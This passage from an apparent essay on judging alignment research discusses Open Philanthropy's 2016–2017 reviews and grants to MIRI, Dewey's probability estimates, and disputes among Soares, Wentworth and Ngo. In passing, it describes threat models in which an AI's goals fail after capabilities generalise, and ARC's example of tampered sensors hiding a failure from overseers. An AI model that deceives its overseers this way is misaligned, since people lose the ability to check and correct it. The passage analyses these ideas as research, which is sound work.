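The portfolio argument also gives no rule for choosing which unlikely assumptions deserve a share. Krakovna limited it to "reasonable" ones without defining the word. A funder could give a 2% probability to each of fifty assumptions, and it can't pay for work on all of them. It could give priority to assumptions that some strong researchers accept, provided it had judged those researchers strong before it knew their views. That would exclude baseless assumptions, but it would also exclude an original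 idea with only one supporter. A portfolio also can't cover possibilities that nobody has thought of. Krakovna's list of neglected assumptions included modular AI systems and less popular learning algorithms, but not language models, which most empirical alignment researchers now study.

She also mentioned a lottery among the proposals that pass a quality check. In the example, drawing lots between A and B would be worth 2.65 on average, less than the 2.8 from choosing correctly but more than the 2.5 from a reviewer who counts her disagreement twice. A lottery also removes the incentive for applicants to profess the funder's views, at least after the quality check. But it treats every proposal in the draw as equally promising, so the careful astrologer would have the same chance as the mathematician unless someone had already ruled out the astrologer's assumption.

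## A documented attempt: Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, 2016 and 2017

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy faced much the same decision as the foundation with the mathematician's application. MIRI wanted money for agent foundations, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisors mostly doubted that the work would do much to reduce risk from AI. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI unusually hard to assess, so it published a long account of its reasoning. It also released nine of the eleven reviews of three finished MIRI papers, along with MIRI's reply, so anyone can check how far the reviewers separated the quality of the work from their doubts about its purpose.

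### Two questions and twelve reviewers

The funder asked how relevant the agenda was to reducing risk from AI, and how much progress MIRI had made on it. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. The funder had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more hires and the funder wanted to know what new people could do. All five results were HRAD research. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to prove. The fifth dealt with how a system can reason reliably about itself.

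The funder's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisors reviewed each of the first four results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI hadn't yet written up its newest result, logical induction, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who both wrote reviews. Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda might matter. Then the advisors and the funder's staff met for a day to compare impressions.

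Nate Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) reproduces an email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan to MIRI. Outside reviewers would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding how to reason with limited computation. They wouldn't have to say whether the results reduced risk from AI. The advisors would also judge how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, "holding aside" their view of its merit, and how much further results like these would help with AI risk, taking its merit into account.

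Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the advisors' form had the same structure. Open Philanthropy first asked the advisors whether the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI had in mind was real. It then asked for a conditional judgement of how much the paper did to address that obstacle, assuming it was real. Finally, it asked how promising the work was compared with other safety research, taking into account both the probability that it was relevant and its importance if it was, which is roughly an expected-value calculation.

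The form's weak point was the order of its questions. An advisor who had just explained why the obstacle probably wasn't real then had to judge the paper as if it were real. In the reverse order, advisors would have recorded that judgement before their doubts.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy reported that internal and external reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one notable exception, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about HOL, a formal logic used in theorem-proving software. Gödel's theorems imply that a system like HOL can't prove its own consistency, which seems to be an obstacle for a program that has to prove its next version is safe. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tower of levels in which each level can rely on proofs from the one below. The height of the tower depends on how strong an assumption about infinite sets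 the user accepts. The external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

Both advisors who read this paper doubted that the obstacle was real, because they expected practical AI systems to reason with trained heuristics or probabilities rather than by proving theorems. One of them still called the paper a meaningful step forward if the obstacle did exist. This advisor thought MIRI's assumptions were moderately less plausible than those behind some other safety research, but that the case for the work's relevance was significantly stronger if the assumptions held. They therefore rated it about as promising as other proposals. The other advisor thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but "less promising than usual" as safety research.

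The reviewers were harsher about *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a paper on learning to make predictions when the correct answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main theorem and suspected that MIRI could repair them with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. The reviewer didn't need an opinion about AI to find the gaps. But the outside reviewers agreed less on how hard the result was. One thought an expert could reproduce it in a couple of weeks, and the other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. They also disagreed about earlier work, with one listing research the paper should have used and the other thinking the problem was too new for any to exist.

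The outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed, although nobody had asked them about AI risk. This is the best evidence that the low marks weren't just disbelief in MIRI's view of alignment. However, the reviewers had their own preferences. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, a paper on probabilities for mathematical statements, disclosed that they worked on a related topic, how decision makers with limited computation should estimate probabilities, and said MIRI's version was less interesting. They also objected that the paper's algorithm takes doubly exponential time, which makes it useless in practice. Soares replied that MIRI wanted an ideal standard of reasoning, not a practical algorithm, and that a very slow algorithm was progress because earlier standards couldn't be computed at all. The reviewer was right about the running time, but whether it is a fault depends on the aim of the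 research.

The advisors' answers to the conditional question also show some leakage. The advisor who publicly reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had fair reasons for thinking it did little about the obstacle. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, for instance, and a system that satisfies them could still be badly overconfident after a limited amount of thinking. But this advisor also wrote that the result didn't feel, "to my aesthetic", like a deep one, and gave an improvement to a popular reinforcement learning algorithm as an example of good research in the area. Someone who doubts that lessons from current methods will carry over wouldn't share that standard. The advisor who reviewed the paper on delays listed approaches that seemed better, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, both on the panel, but called the list a very biased sample.

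The advisors also had to guess which assumptions they were granting. The form had a field for how MIRI thought the paper's questions related to AI risk. One advisor left it blank, and another offered to "speculate", suggesting that MIRI expected AI systems to rewrite themselves until they fitted a formal theory of rationality. Soares answered that this was plausible but not high on his list of concerns. His main reason for the research was that people will probably find it easier to make a system safe if they understand in principle how it reasons. The advisors would not have had to guess if they had been given a half-page statement of MIRI's reasons that Soares had agreed to.

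The advisors compared the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would do substantially better. The comparison covers only those five results, so it is less damning for a group of researchers than it sounds. Soares later said that MIRI had published ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The advisors also judged MIRI's pace by the standards of ordinary academic research, since hardly anyone outside MIRI worked on the same problems.

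The advisors generally didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial, though some thought it would help but that progress would be difficult. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and added that some advisors thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well.

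### MIRI's forecast and its reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to predict them. For each paper Soares gave the chances that reviewers would call it bad, "meh" or good. The table has his figures for "good".

| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisors, on progress by MIRI's standards | Advisors, on importance for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 10% | 50% | 15% |
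| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | a little under 45% | about 20% |
| *Optimal Predictors* (a draft) | 25% | about 45% or a little less | about 20% |

Soares predicted the general tone of the reviews well and the details less well. If the four outcomes in the second column were independent, his numbers implied about a 50% chance that at least one paper would impress the outside reviewers. One did, but it was a paper he had thought unlikely to impress them. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reviewer did.

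According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted more broadly that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that were exactly right, the funder could have learned nothing about progress from the reviews. But Soares gave roughly even odds that the advisors would see good progress by MIRI's own standards, so their low marks on that question were some evidence against MIRI. In the published reviews, the HOL paper did well on that question and the other two papers did badly. The funder said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, apart from the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

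Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was particularly compelling alone. He thought their value was in the conflict between them. The method in *Inductive Coherence* assigns probabilities that respect logical relations, so if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities never add up to more than 1. The method in *Asymptotic Convergence* learns from patterns, so after seeing many digits of π it gives a distant digit the same probability of being 5 as of being 3. The obvious ways of achieving each property turned out to be incompatible, and trying to reconcile them led MIRI to logical induction. Soares had told Beckstead beforehand that he counted the two papers as a single result. The funder sent them to separate reviewers, which made it harder for anyone to see the contribution MIRI cared about.

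Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that difficulty makes research valuable. In comments MIRI sent before the reviews, he wrote that techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have simple cores that look obvious afterwards, and that hard proofs are a sign that MIRI is still confused. He may be right about many useful ideas, and the reviewers' estimates of how long a student would need don't measure usefulness. But his view makes it hard for any result to count against MIRI, because an easy result may be profound and a hard one shows honest struggle. A funder would need other evidence of progress, such as researchers outside MIRI using the simple idea.

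In an online discussion after the grant, Soares blamed part of the outcome on his own communication. Dewey had asked which specific failure in an AI system each line of research would prevent. Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI mostly doesn't choose its problems that way. Halfway through the process, a summary by Dewey revealed many misunderstandings. A critic replied that Dewey had worked with MIRI before and spent 100 hours on the question, so weak research was a better explanation than poor communication. The misunderstandings were real, but they don't explain the gaps in the proof or how easy the outside reviewers found one of the papers. They mostly affect the conclusion about relevance, which the funder had already called the less certain one.

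### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided on $500,000 for one year because of its doubts about both progress and relevance. It said it could have made a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million, and that it chose the one that would most accurately signal its attitude. It didn't publish a probability that the agenda's assumptions were true or an estimate of what the work would be worth if they were.

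Several of the funder's reasons for making a grant at all concerned the research. The funder was unsure of its assessment, partly because few people were clearly qualified to make one. Of the four advisors, Christiano had thought about the relevant topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If the work was better than it looked, money would matter more there than elsewhere, since MIRI was unlikely to attract traditional funders. MIRI had also started a second research agenda, closer to machine learning, that the funder might come to like better. MIRI's pessimism about standard approaches also added variety to the field. Krakovna made the same portfolio argument a year later.

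Other reasons were unrelated to the five papers. As early as 2001, when few others were paying attention, MIRI had written about the value alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system goals that match what people want. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

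The reservations were just as mixed. The funder thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and worried that MIRI had little hands-on experience with machine learning. A funder may reasonably count all these things, but because they all went into a single sum, the $500,000 doesn't show how much the funder thought the research was worth. The funder did say that the amount was similar to what it expected to give good academic groups, and that MIRI's research alone was worth less than theirs.

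The worry about machine-learning experience seems to be about the organisation, but it also depends on an assumption about how to do safety research. The funder explained its intuition that safety research works best when closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning, and MIRI disagreed. A reviewer who had already marked the agenda down because she preferred empirical work would count that preference twice by treating MIRI's inexperience as a separate weakness.

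### Dewey's probabilities

In 2017 Dewey published an essay about his own view of HRAD. He understood MIRI's case to be that people may be unable to intervene once advanced AI is capable enough, and that without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, they will make many mistakes designing it. Even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. This resembles the deconfusion case that Rice and Manheim later described. Dewey had also tried more detailed versions, but neither he nor his colleagues found them persuasive, and they didn't seem to capture MIRI's views.

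Soares called the summary decent and corrected one step in a public comment. He was concerned that some choices that look small early on make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the early 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He expected a seriously flawed design most often to fail to work at all, or to be misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. Arguing against the claim that any minor mistake could be catastrophic would therefore not have addressed his position.

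Dewey gave rough probabilities for how useful HRAD would be.

| Claim | Dewey's probability |
|---|---|
| HRAD's descriptions of reasoning will apply to early advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research | about 20% |
| It would be very helpful once other alignment research is taken into account | about 10% |

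Dewey lowered his estimate from 20% to 10% because he thought an alternative, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, had about a 75% chance of being more promising. If this alternative made HRAD unnecessary 75% of the time, independently of everything else, the 20% would become 5%. His 10% makes sense if HRAD is most useful where learning from people fails, and he did say that serious problems with the alternative would make him more optimistic about HRAD.

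He also let his opinion of MIRI's researchers influence his opinion of their assumptions. He considered them thoughtful, with a good record on risks from AI, and thought it would be a mistake to assign only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. He therefore moved some way towards their view, which is consistent with Bayes' rule, and gave this as a reason his estimate wasn't lower.

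One of Dewey's main reasons for doubting HRAD was that it had fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. Lack of support is hard to interpret, since a field can ignore good work that uses unfamiliar language. Dewey thought this had happened to another part of MIRI's research, its work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He was fairly sure this work was a very significant step forward for philosophers, but few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication.

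Dewey explained why he didn't excuse HRAD in the same way. A very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated MIRI's decision theory and convinced him it was good, and he knew of no good objections to it. He had no comparable endorsement of HRAD from machine-learning researchers. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised the HOL paper, so he doubted they were simply dismissing outsiders. AI researchers had also taken an interest in other topics from MIRI, such as how to build systems that accept correction.

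This is a sensible way to use other people's opinions, but it makes the result depend on a few people. Dewey's good opinion of the decision theory rested mostly on the views of a few philosophers, and he said he would have discarded his own assessment if they had disagreed. A few enthusiastic AI researchers could presumably have changed his mind about HRAD too, though he said he didn't know how many it would take.

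He supported some HRAD research at about MIRI's existing size, because other funders would neglect it and further work would show whether it deserved more support. He was ambivalent about paying MIRI to expand it. He expected some of his estimates to prove badly calibrated.

### The $3.75 million grant

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, aiming to provide about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant and not far below the $1.5 million a year Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016.

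The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of the funder's close advisors and the field in general considered this researcher outstanding. The funder had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI's approach, because by then it had made several other grants in the field.

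On balance, the advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical about the value of MIRI's research. But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is an expected-value argument based on a small probability of a large benefit, so a funder can accept it and still doubt the agenda.

It is less clear which of the two quantities the review should have changed. Praise for the mathematics of logical induction is evidence of good execution, so it should raise the estimate of how valuable MIRI's work is if the agenda's assumptions are true. It is little evidence about whether formal theories of reasoning will apply to neural networks, unless the reviewer also judged that. The funder didn't specify in its announcement what the reviewer praised. Its sentence about a nontrivial chance of extreme value combines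 the probability and the payoff, so a reader can't tell which one went up. In 2016 the funder had reported progress and relevance as separate findings.

Dewey's reasoning offers one defence. If a lack of enthusiasm among strong researchers counts against relevance, then an enthusiast should count in its favour. How much depends on how many people the funder asked. If one outstanding researcher in ten would be excited about logical induction regardless of its usefulness, a funder that asked ten of them would find at least one enthusiast about 65% of the time, so finding one would be weak evidence. The funder didn't report how many it had approached.

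The evidence also concerned a better result, logical induction. In 2016 only Dewey and Christiano had been able to review it, and MIRI already thought it more impressive than its earlier work. The funder had said then that it would probably increase its support if a strong argument emerged for both the relevance and the technical quality of MIRI's research. The new review provided that argument for technical quality, but the funder acknowledged that the relevance was about as doubtful as before.

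### What has happened since

MIRI soon changed direction, moving its main effort in 2017 from agent foundations to a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research. The larger grant was for general support, so much of the money probably went to work that the reviewers had never seen. A Timelines Wiki discussion page, *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, says MIRI began keeping its research private by default in 2018. After that, outsiders could not have repeated the 2016 review with MIRI's latest results. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed". Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale.

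According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority had become public communication and policy. MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI (2024) then announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Garrabrant was the first author of both *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*.

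MIRI gave lack of time as its reason and didn't say that a theory of reasoning would be useless, so this doesn't prove that the sceptical advisors were right. In the mathematician's chain of claims, it lowers the estimate for the claim that understanding will reach developers in time. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organisation that wants to pause AI wouldn't also sponsor the research that the pause is supposed to make time for. The question is fair, because a long halt would make slow theoretical work more valuable.

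The condition in the advisors' claim about deep learning now looks much more likely to hold. The 20 years run until 2036. Today's most capable AI systems are built with deep learning, and Chen and colleagues found that AI agents based on them can already do some alignment research. MIRI's staff moved in the same direction. In a late 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI's leadership also said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of them think dangerous AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms.

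If the condition holds, the advisors would expect MIRI's 2016 results to be of little use, though this remains a prediction. Dewey said in 2017 that he would most likely be persuaded by a complete formal account of reasoning used to explain or fix a real AI system, and a funder could look for such a case today. His preferred alternative has done well in one respect, since companies now routinely train models on human examples and feedback. But Hubinger and Leike still disagree about whether that is enough for systems that people can't supervise.

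Abram Demski, who also co-wrote *Inductive Coherence*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated his team, that he had been out of work for a little over a month, and that he was applying for grants. A funder considering his application couldn't rely on most of the reasons that supported MIRI's 2016 grant, such as its early writing on value alignment and the organisations it had helped to start. The funder would have to decide how good his research was and how likely it was to matter.

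## What alignment camps claim when they dismiss each other's researchers

A funder who wanted a quick opinion of Demski or the mathematician could read what other alignment researchers have written about their kind of work. There is plenty, much of it harsh. But a remark such as "agent foundations people aren't working on the real problem" could be a criticism of an assumption, the work or the people, and each criticism would need different evidence.

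| What the critic is claiming | Example about the mathematician | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda's assumptions are false | Theorems about idealised agents won't help with neural networks | Engineers keep finding faults in real models without using the theory |
| The work is poor | His main proof has a gap | The step where the proof fails |
| He lacks ability | He doesn't know enough machine learning to see the problem | Questions he couldn't answer and comparable researchers could |
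| He has the wrong motive | He defends theory because his salary depends on it | His arguments change when his funding does |
| He is avoiding something | He studies two agents because the general case scared him off | Notes or drafts that show when he switched and why |

A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, and critics in both camps often make several at once.

### Soares on the hard part of the problem

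In 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen alignment approaches, most of them from outside MIRI. He asked whether each would help with the sharp left turn if it achieved everything its supporters hoped for. The question assumes the researchers carry out their plans well, so a bad answer criticizes the agenda but not the researchers' skill.

One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares compared this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, but he thought nobody knew how to make an AI keep pursuing even that goal after its capabilities suddenly generalised (the "sharp left turn"). Truth is much harder to define, so the plan needed a solution to the diamond problem, and in his view it didn't offer one. People can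 dispute his premise about the sharp left turn, but his argument from it is clear and is about the plan.

Soares concluded that at least nine of the approaches either assumed the central problem away or tried to get around it. He thought four others were attacking part of it. Three were lines of research supported by MIRI, which he ran, and the fourth was Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions", the idea that very different minds will form similar concepts because the world favours them. He still doubted Wentworth's main hypothesis, and he guessed that research like that of the MIRI-supported groups would take a century at its current pace. He pointed out the overlap between his approval and MIRI's support, explaining that MIRI offered money to almost everyone whose work passed his test. A reader should therefore treat MIRI's funding and Soares's approval as one opinion.

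Soares called all the people he criticised virtuous and said he applauded their efforts. He was less generous about newcomers to the field, writing that at worst they ended up advancing AI under "a thin veneer of alignment research", and that some used the word "alignment" so loosely that they could "convince themselves that alignment is actually easy". These are claims about avoidance and motive, and he gave no examples of such people.

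Several of the researchers Soares named said he had misdescribed their plans. He had written most of the review as conversations with imaginary versions of them, and had shown few of them the drafts because consulting people was delaying publication. He admitted this and apologised for any mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had asked him to use their real words, but Armstrong still replied that Soares had focused on a minor part of their method. Someone at ARC said that its research on eliciting latent knowledge wasn't meant to address the sharp left turn.

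Others thought the description was fair enough but disputed the assumption. Rohin Shah considered a sharp left turn unlikely and said he was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he did expect. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. One of the people behind the truthfulness proposal agreed that it didn't attempt the hard part. He said he couldn't yet see that part clearly and feared that attacking it too early would produce work he'd later consider irrelevant. He preferred to build up related knowledge and check back from time to time. He wrote that Soares could berate him for that choice, but he didn't accept "the charge of missing the point". If this account is right, Soares was correct about what the proposal would achieve but wrong that this researcher had failed to engage with the problem.

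Christiano objected to how Soares chose his target. Christiano looks for the hardest difficulties that he can illustrate with concrete cases, and he thought Soares relied more on a rough intuition about which part was hard. Another researcher suspected that Christiano was ignoring the possibility that stating the problem precisely was the hard part. Christiano explained that by "concrete" he meant being able to show particular approaches failing in particular cases, not being formal. The other researcher largely accepted this, so part of Christiano's apparent failure to face the problem came from their different understandings of "concrete".

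### Wentworth's explanation of the field

John Wentworth says much more about people in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he calls a postmortem. He starts with the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He says most alignment researchers do the same, choosing easy problems over ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.

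He mostly takes this claim as given. He says that answering every researcher's reasons would take hundreds of pages, and refers readers to his own earlier series and to Soares's 2022 review. Then he tries to explain how so many people came to make this mistake. He apologises to the researchers, admits that he is being unfair to them, and tells them that "the grownups are talking".

Readers who share his premise might reasonably want such an explanation, but a funder who doubts the premise should give the explanation less weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that most empirical work misses the important problems. She also thinks that half of empirical researchers have retreated from something harder if this is true, and hardly any have if it is false. The chance that a particular applicant has done so is then about 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. Wentworth is nearly sure of the premise, so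 with the same estimates for researchers he would put the chance close to 50%.

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect, which doesn't require anyone to be foolish. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem that matters, but funders can measure output far more easily than importance.

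To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. After a year, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have something to show, and only those people get more money. That leaves five people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones, so 89% of those still funded work on easy problems. The result would be the same if the hard problems were a waste of time. Wentworth accepts that, on this model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

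So selection makes the popularity of the empirical approach weak evidence that its researchers are right, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Dewey counted HRAD's lack of strong supporters among AI researchers against it, and this kind of selection would weaken that inference. Selection affects theorists too, because they also need something to show for a grant, and a theorem about two agents is easier to finish than one about agents in general.

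Wentworth applies the same idea to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to advanced AI and hears from two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. The characters are clearly modeled on Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Eliezer's view rules out racing, while Paul's might just permit it, so Sam makes a distorted version of Paul's view company policy. If this is accurate, it explains why a company would like an assumption, but it has no bearing on whether the assumption is true. Wentworth is also accusing executives rather than researchers, since Sam's company misrepresents Paul in the story.

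The second explanation is that researchers avoid hard problems. A newcomer called Carol starts on eliciting latent knowledge and reaches the difficulty in ARC's vault example, where tampered sensors can hide a failure from everyone. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to begin, and "reflexively flinches away" to something easier. She may then justify the switch by adding a simplifying assumption and calling the problem impossible without it, by saying that partial progress is useful, or by saying that her work will help near-term AI systems that can then solve the rest. But Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat the work as useful.

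Wentworth has a little evidence that people do this. Participants at a workshop tried to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move, and they apparently kept adding false assumptions and declaring the level impossible without them. This makes it plausible that people like Carol exist, but it doesn't show how many alignment researchers are like her. One of her justifications is Leike's plan, which Leike has defended in public at length, and he expects the same objection. Wentworth adds that someone who has flinched will always find another justification when they lose an argument. If so, he can't tell from anyone's reasons whether they flinched.

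Wentworth's third claim is that most people entering the field aren't skilled enough. He blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which he says attract fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and that the knowledge comes only from years of study. He doesn't insist on a doctorate, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see ways forward immediately, and he gives the people at ILIAD, a theory conference on alignment, as an example.

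Anyone could check part of this by comparing researchers' backgrounds with what they later produced, but Wentworth offers only his impressions. His measure of success also depends heavily on his own views, because he counts someone as capable if they see a way into the problems he considers central, and he decides whether it is a real way in. A physicist who studied the field and chose to run experiments on language models might not count as capable.

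### What Wentworth's reviewers said

About a year later, reviewers returned to the post as part of LessWrong's annual look back at older writing. One gave it a score of −4 and said that most of it read as someone who likes physics-style approaches complaining that the average researcher's taste is different from his. This reviewer had several more specific objections:

- Much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems that people can make progress on.
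- Wentworth is wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of people at MATS.
- Most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Expecting better of alignment sets an unusually high standard.
- Even the people at ILIAD were divided about the post.

The reviewer gave no figures on MATS, but by summer 2026 the programme was making offers to about one in 18 applicants. Its fellows are therefore unlikely to be typical of the clubs Wentworth describes, though a low acceptance rate doesn't show that they could do physics. The point about tractability is stronger, because if Bob can finish ten useful small things in the time Alice takes to fail at one large one, his choice may be right even if her problem was more important. This assumes the small things are useful, a question Wentworth set aside at the start.

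A second reviewer disliked the whole genre, calling it "armchair psychologizing" about which mental failings make one's opponents disagree. They also found the proposal to recruit smarter people uninteresting.

A third reviewer gave it +4 and thought the accounts of streetlighting, recruitment and flinching were insightful, and very important if true. But they disagreed that good alignment work has to start by confronting the central problem. They thought someone with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great work by following them, and that the field might do better to aim at deep scientific understanding. On that view, a researcher who leaves the sensor problem to study something puzzling in a real network may be showing good judgement rather than flinching, and it is hard to tell which from the choice alone.

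### Praising Christiano and rejecting his agenda

Empirical researchers also dismiss theorists, sometimes more politely. In 2023 one advocate of machine-learning research on alignment surveyed the field and found nearly all of it inadequate. The advocate called Christiano the most respected alignment researcher in most circles and credited him with useful ideas, including eliciting latent knowledge, but was very sceptical of his then-current work on "heuristic arguments" and mocked it as an attempt to solve alignment with over-clever proofs. The advocate expected progress in alignment to come as it has in deep learning, almost entirely from experiments and often through crude tricks and intuition.

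This separates the person from the agenda better than Wentworth does, because the advocate doesn't suggest that Christiano chose theory out of fear of experiments or inability to do them. The praise also has some practical content, since the advocate rejected one part of the work at Christiano's organisation, ARC, but was very excited about its other work at the time, testing models for dangerous abilities.

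But the advocate did not address how well ARC was doing the theoretical work. ARC intends heuristic arguments to be weaker than proofs, as a way to reason about what a network will probably do when a proof is not feasible. Christiano had said that ARC was trying to produce working algorithms and then find cases where they fail. A reader who knew only the advocate's description would expect a different project. Open Philanthropy's advisors had also doubted a theoretical agenda, but they had read the papers.

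The argument from deep learning's history is about the agenda's assumptions, and one weakness is that researchers can measure capability directly but not alignment. The advocate accepted that people won't be able to supervise superhuman systems, and wanted to test ideas in experiments that resemble the future problem. This might work, but it relies on continuity between those experiments and the future problem, which many theorists doubt.

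Christiano may also be an easy case, because his experimental work at OpenAI gave empirical researchers their own reasons to respect him. The same survey contains a couple of sentences about MIRI's researchers, saying that abstract work on decision theory wouldn't solve the problem. The advocate neither praised nor criticised their ability. If the courtesy depends on having succeeded at experiments, a theorist who has never run any won't receive it.

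Politeness can also make a dismissal harder to answer. Because Wentworth had said what he thought of newcomers, his readers could tell him he was wrong about MATS. If a reviewer privately thinks Christiano has lost his way but writes only that she respects him and doubts his agenda, he can't correct her opinion of him. The funder should ask her whether she would back him on a different project. If she hesitates, she has an opinion about him that she hasn't explained.

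### Ngo and the defenders of pragmatic alignment

Richard Ngo, who had by then left OpenAI, makes a broader accusation in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field's last decade. He argues that alignment researchers did much to speed up AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in the name of safety. He calls the outlook behind this "pragmatic alignment". He says its adherents justified work by its expected effect on how AI would turn out, and almost never challenged people who misused such arguments.

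Part of Ngo's case is about assumptions, which both sides can debate without discussing anyone's motives. Many researchers had worried about an "overhang", a buildup of unused potential that later causes a sudden jump in AI capabilities. On that view, using up some of the potential early makes progress smoother. Ngo says that people applied the argument to whatever they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would hold AI back. One reader thought he had attacked the wrong version of the argument. According to this reader, everyone agreed that work now would bring dangerous AI sooner, and the claim was only that the dangerous period would then last longer, because there would be less hardware when it began.

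Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving each proposed ways to supervise AI systems that outperform people, but Ngo thinks their theories had little effect on the engineering that followed. He calls that engineering impressive but says it differed little from what someone who only wanted more capable models would have done.

Ngo's most serious claims are about people's reasoning. He thinks money, prestige and a wish to feel important led researchers, himself included, to accept bad arguments, and he says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Some of his evidence does bear on how people reasoned. He recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in person and in writing that faster progress on algorithms would help prevent a hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Someone mainly worried about too much hardware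 would be unlikely to do both.

The evidence about Christiano is weaker. Christiano had written that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead of human feedback. Ngo found this suspect because OpenAI's raters had preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, noted that the smaller model was probably fitted too closely to those raters. Ngo first said this didn't change his point much, but when a reader pressed him, he agreed that it could greatly reduce the smaller model's advantage. Christiano may still have been wrong about ChatGPT, but this comparison is now only weak evidence that he was rationalising.

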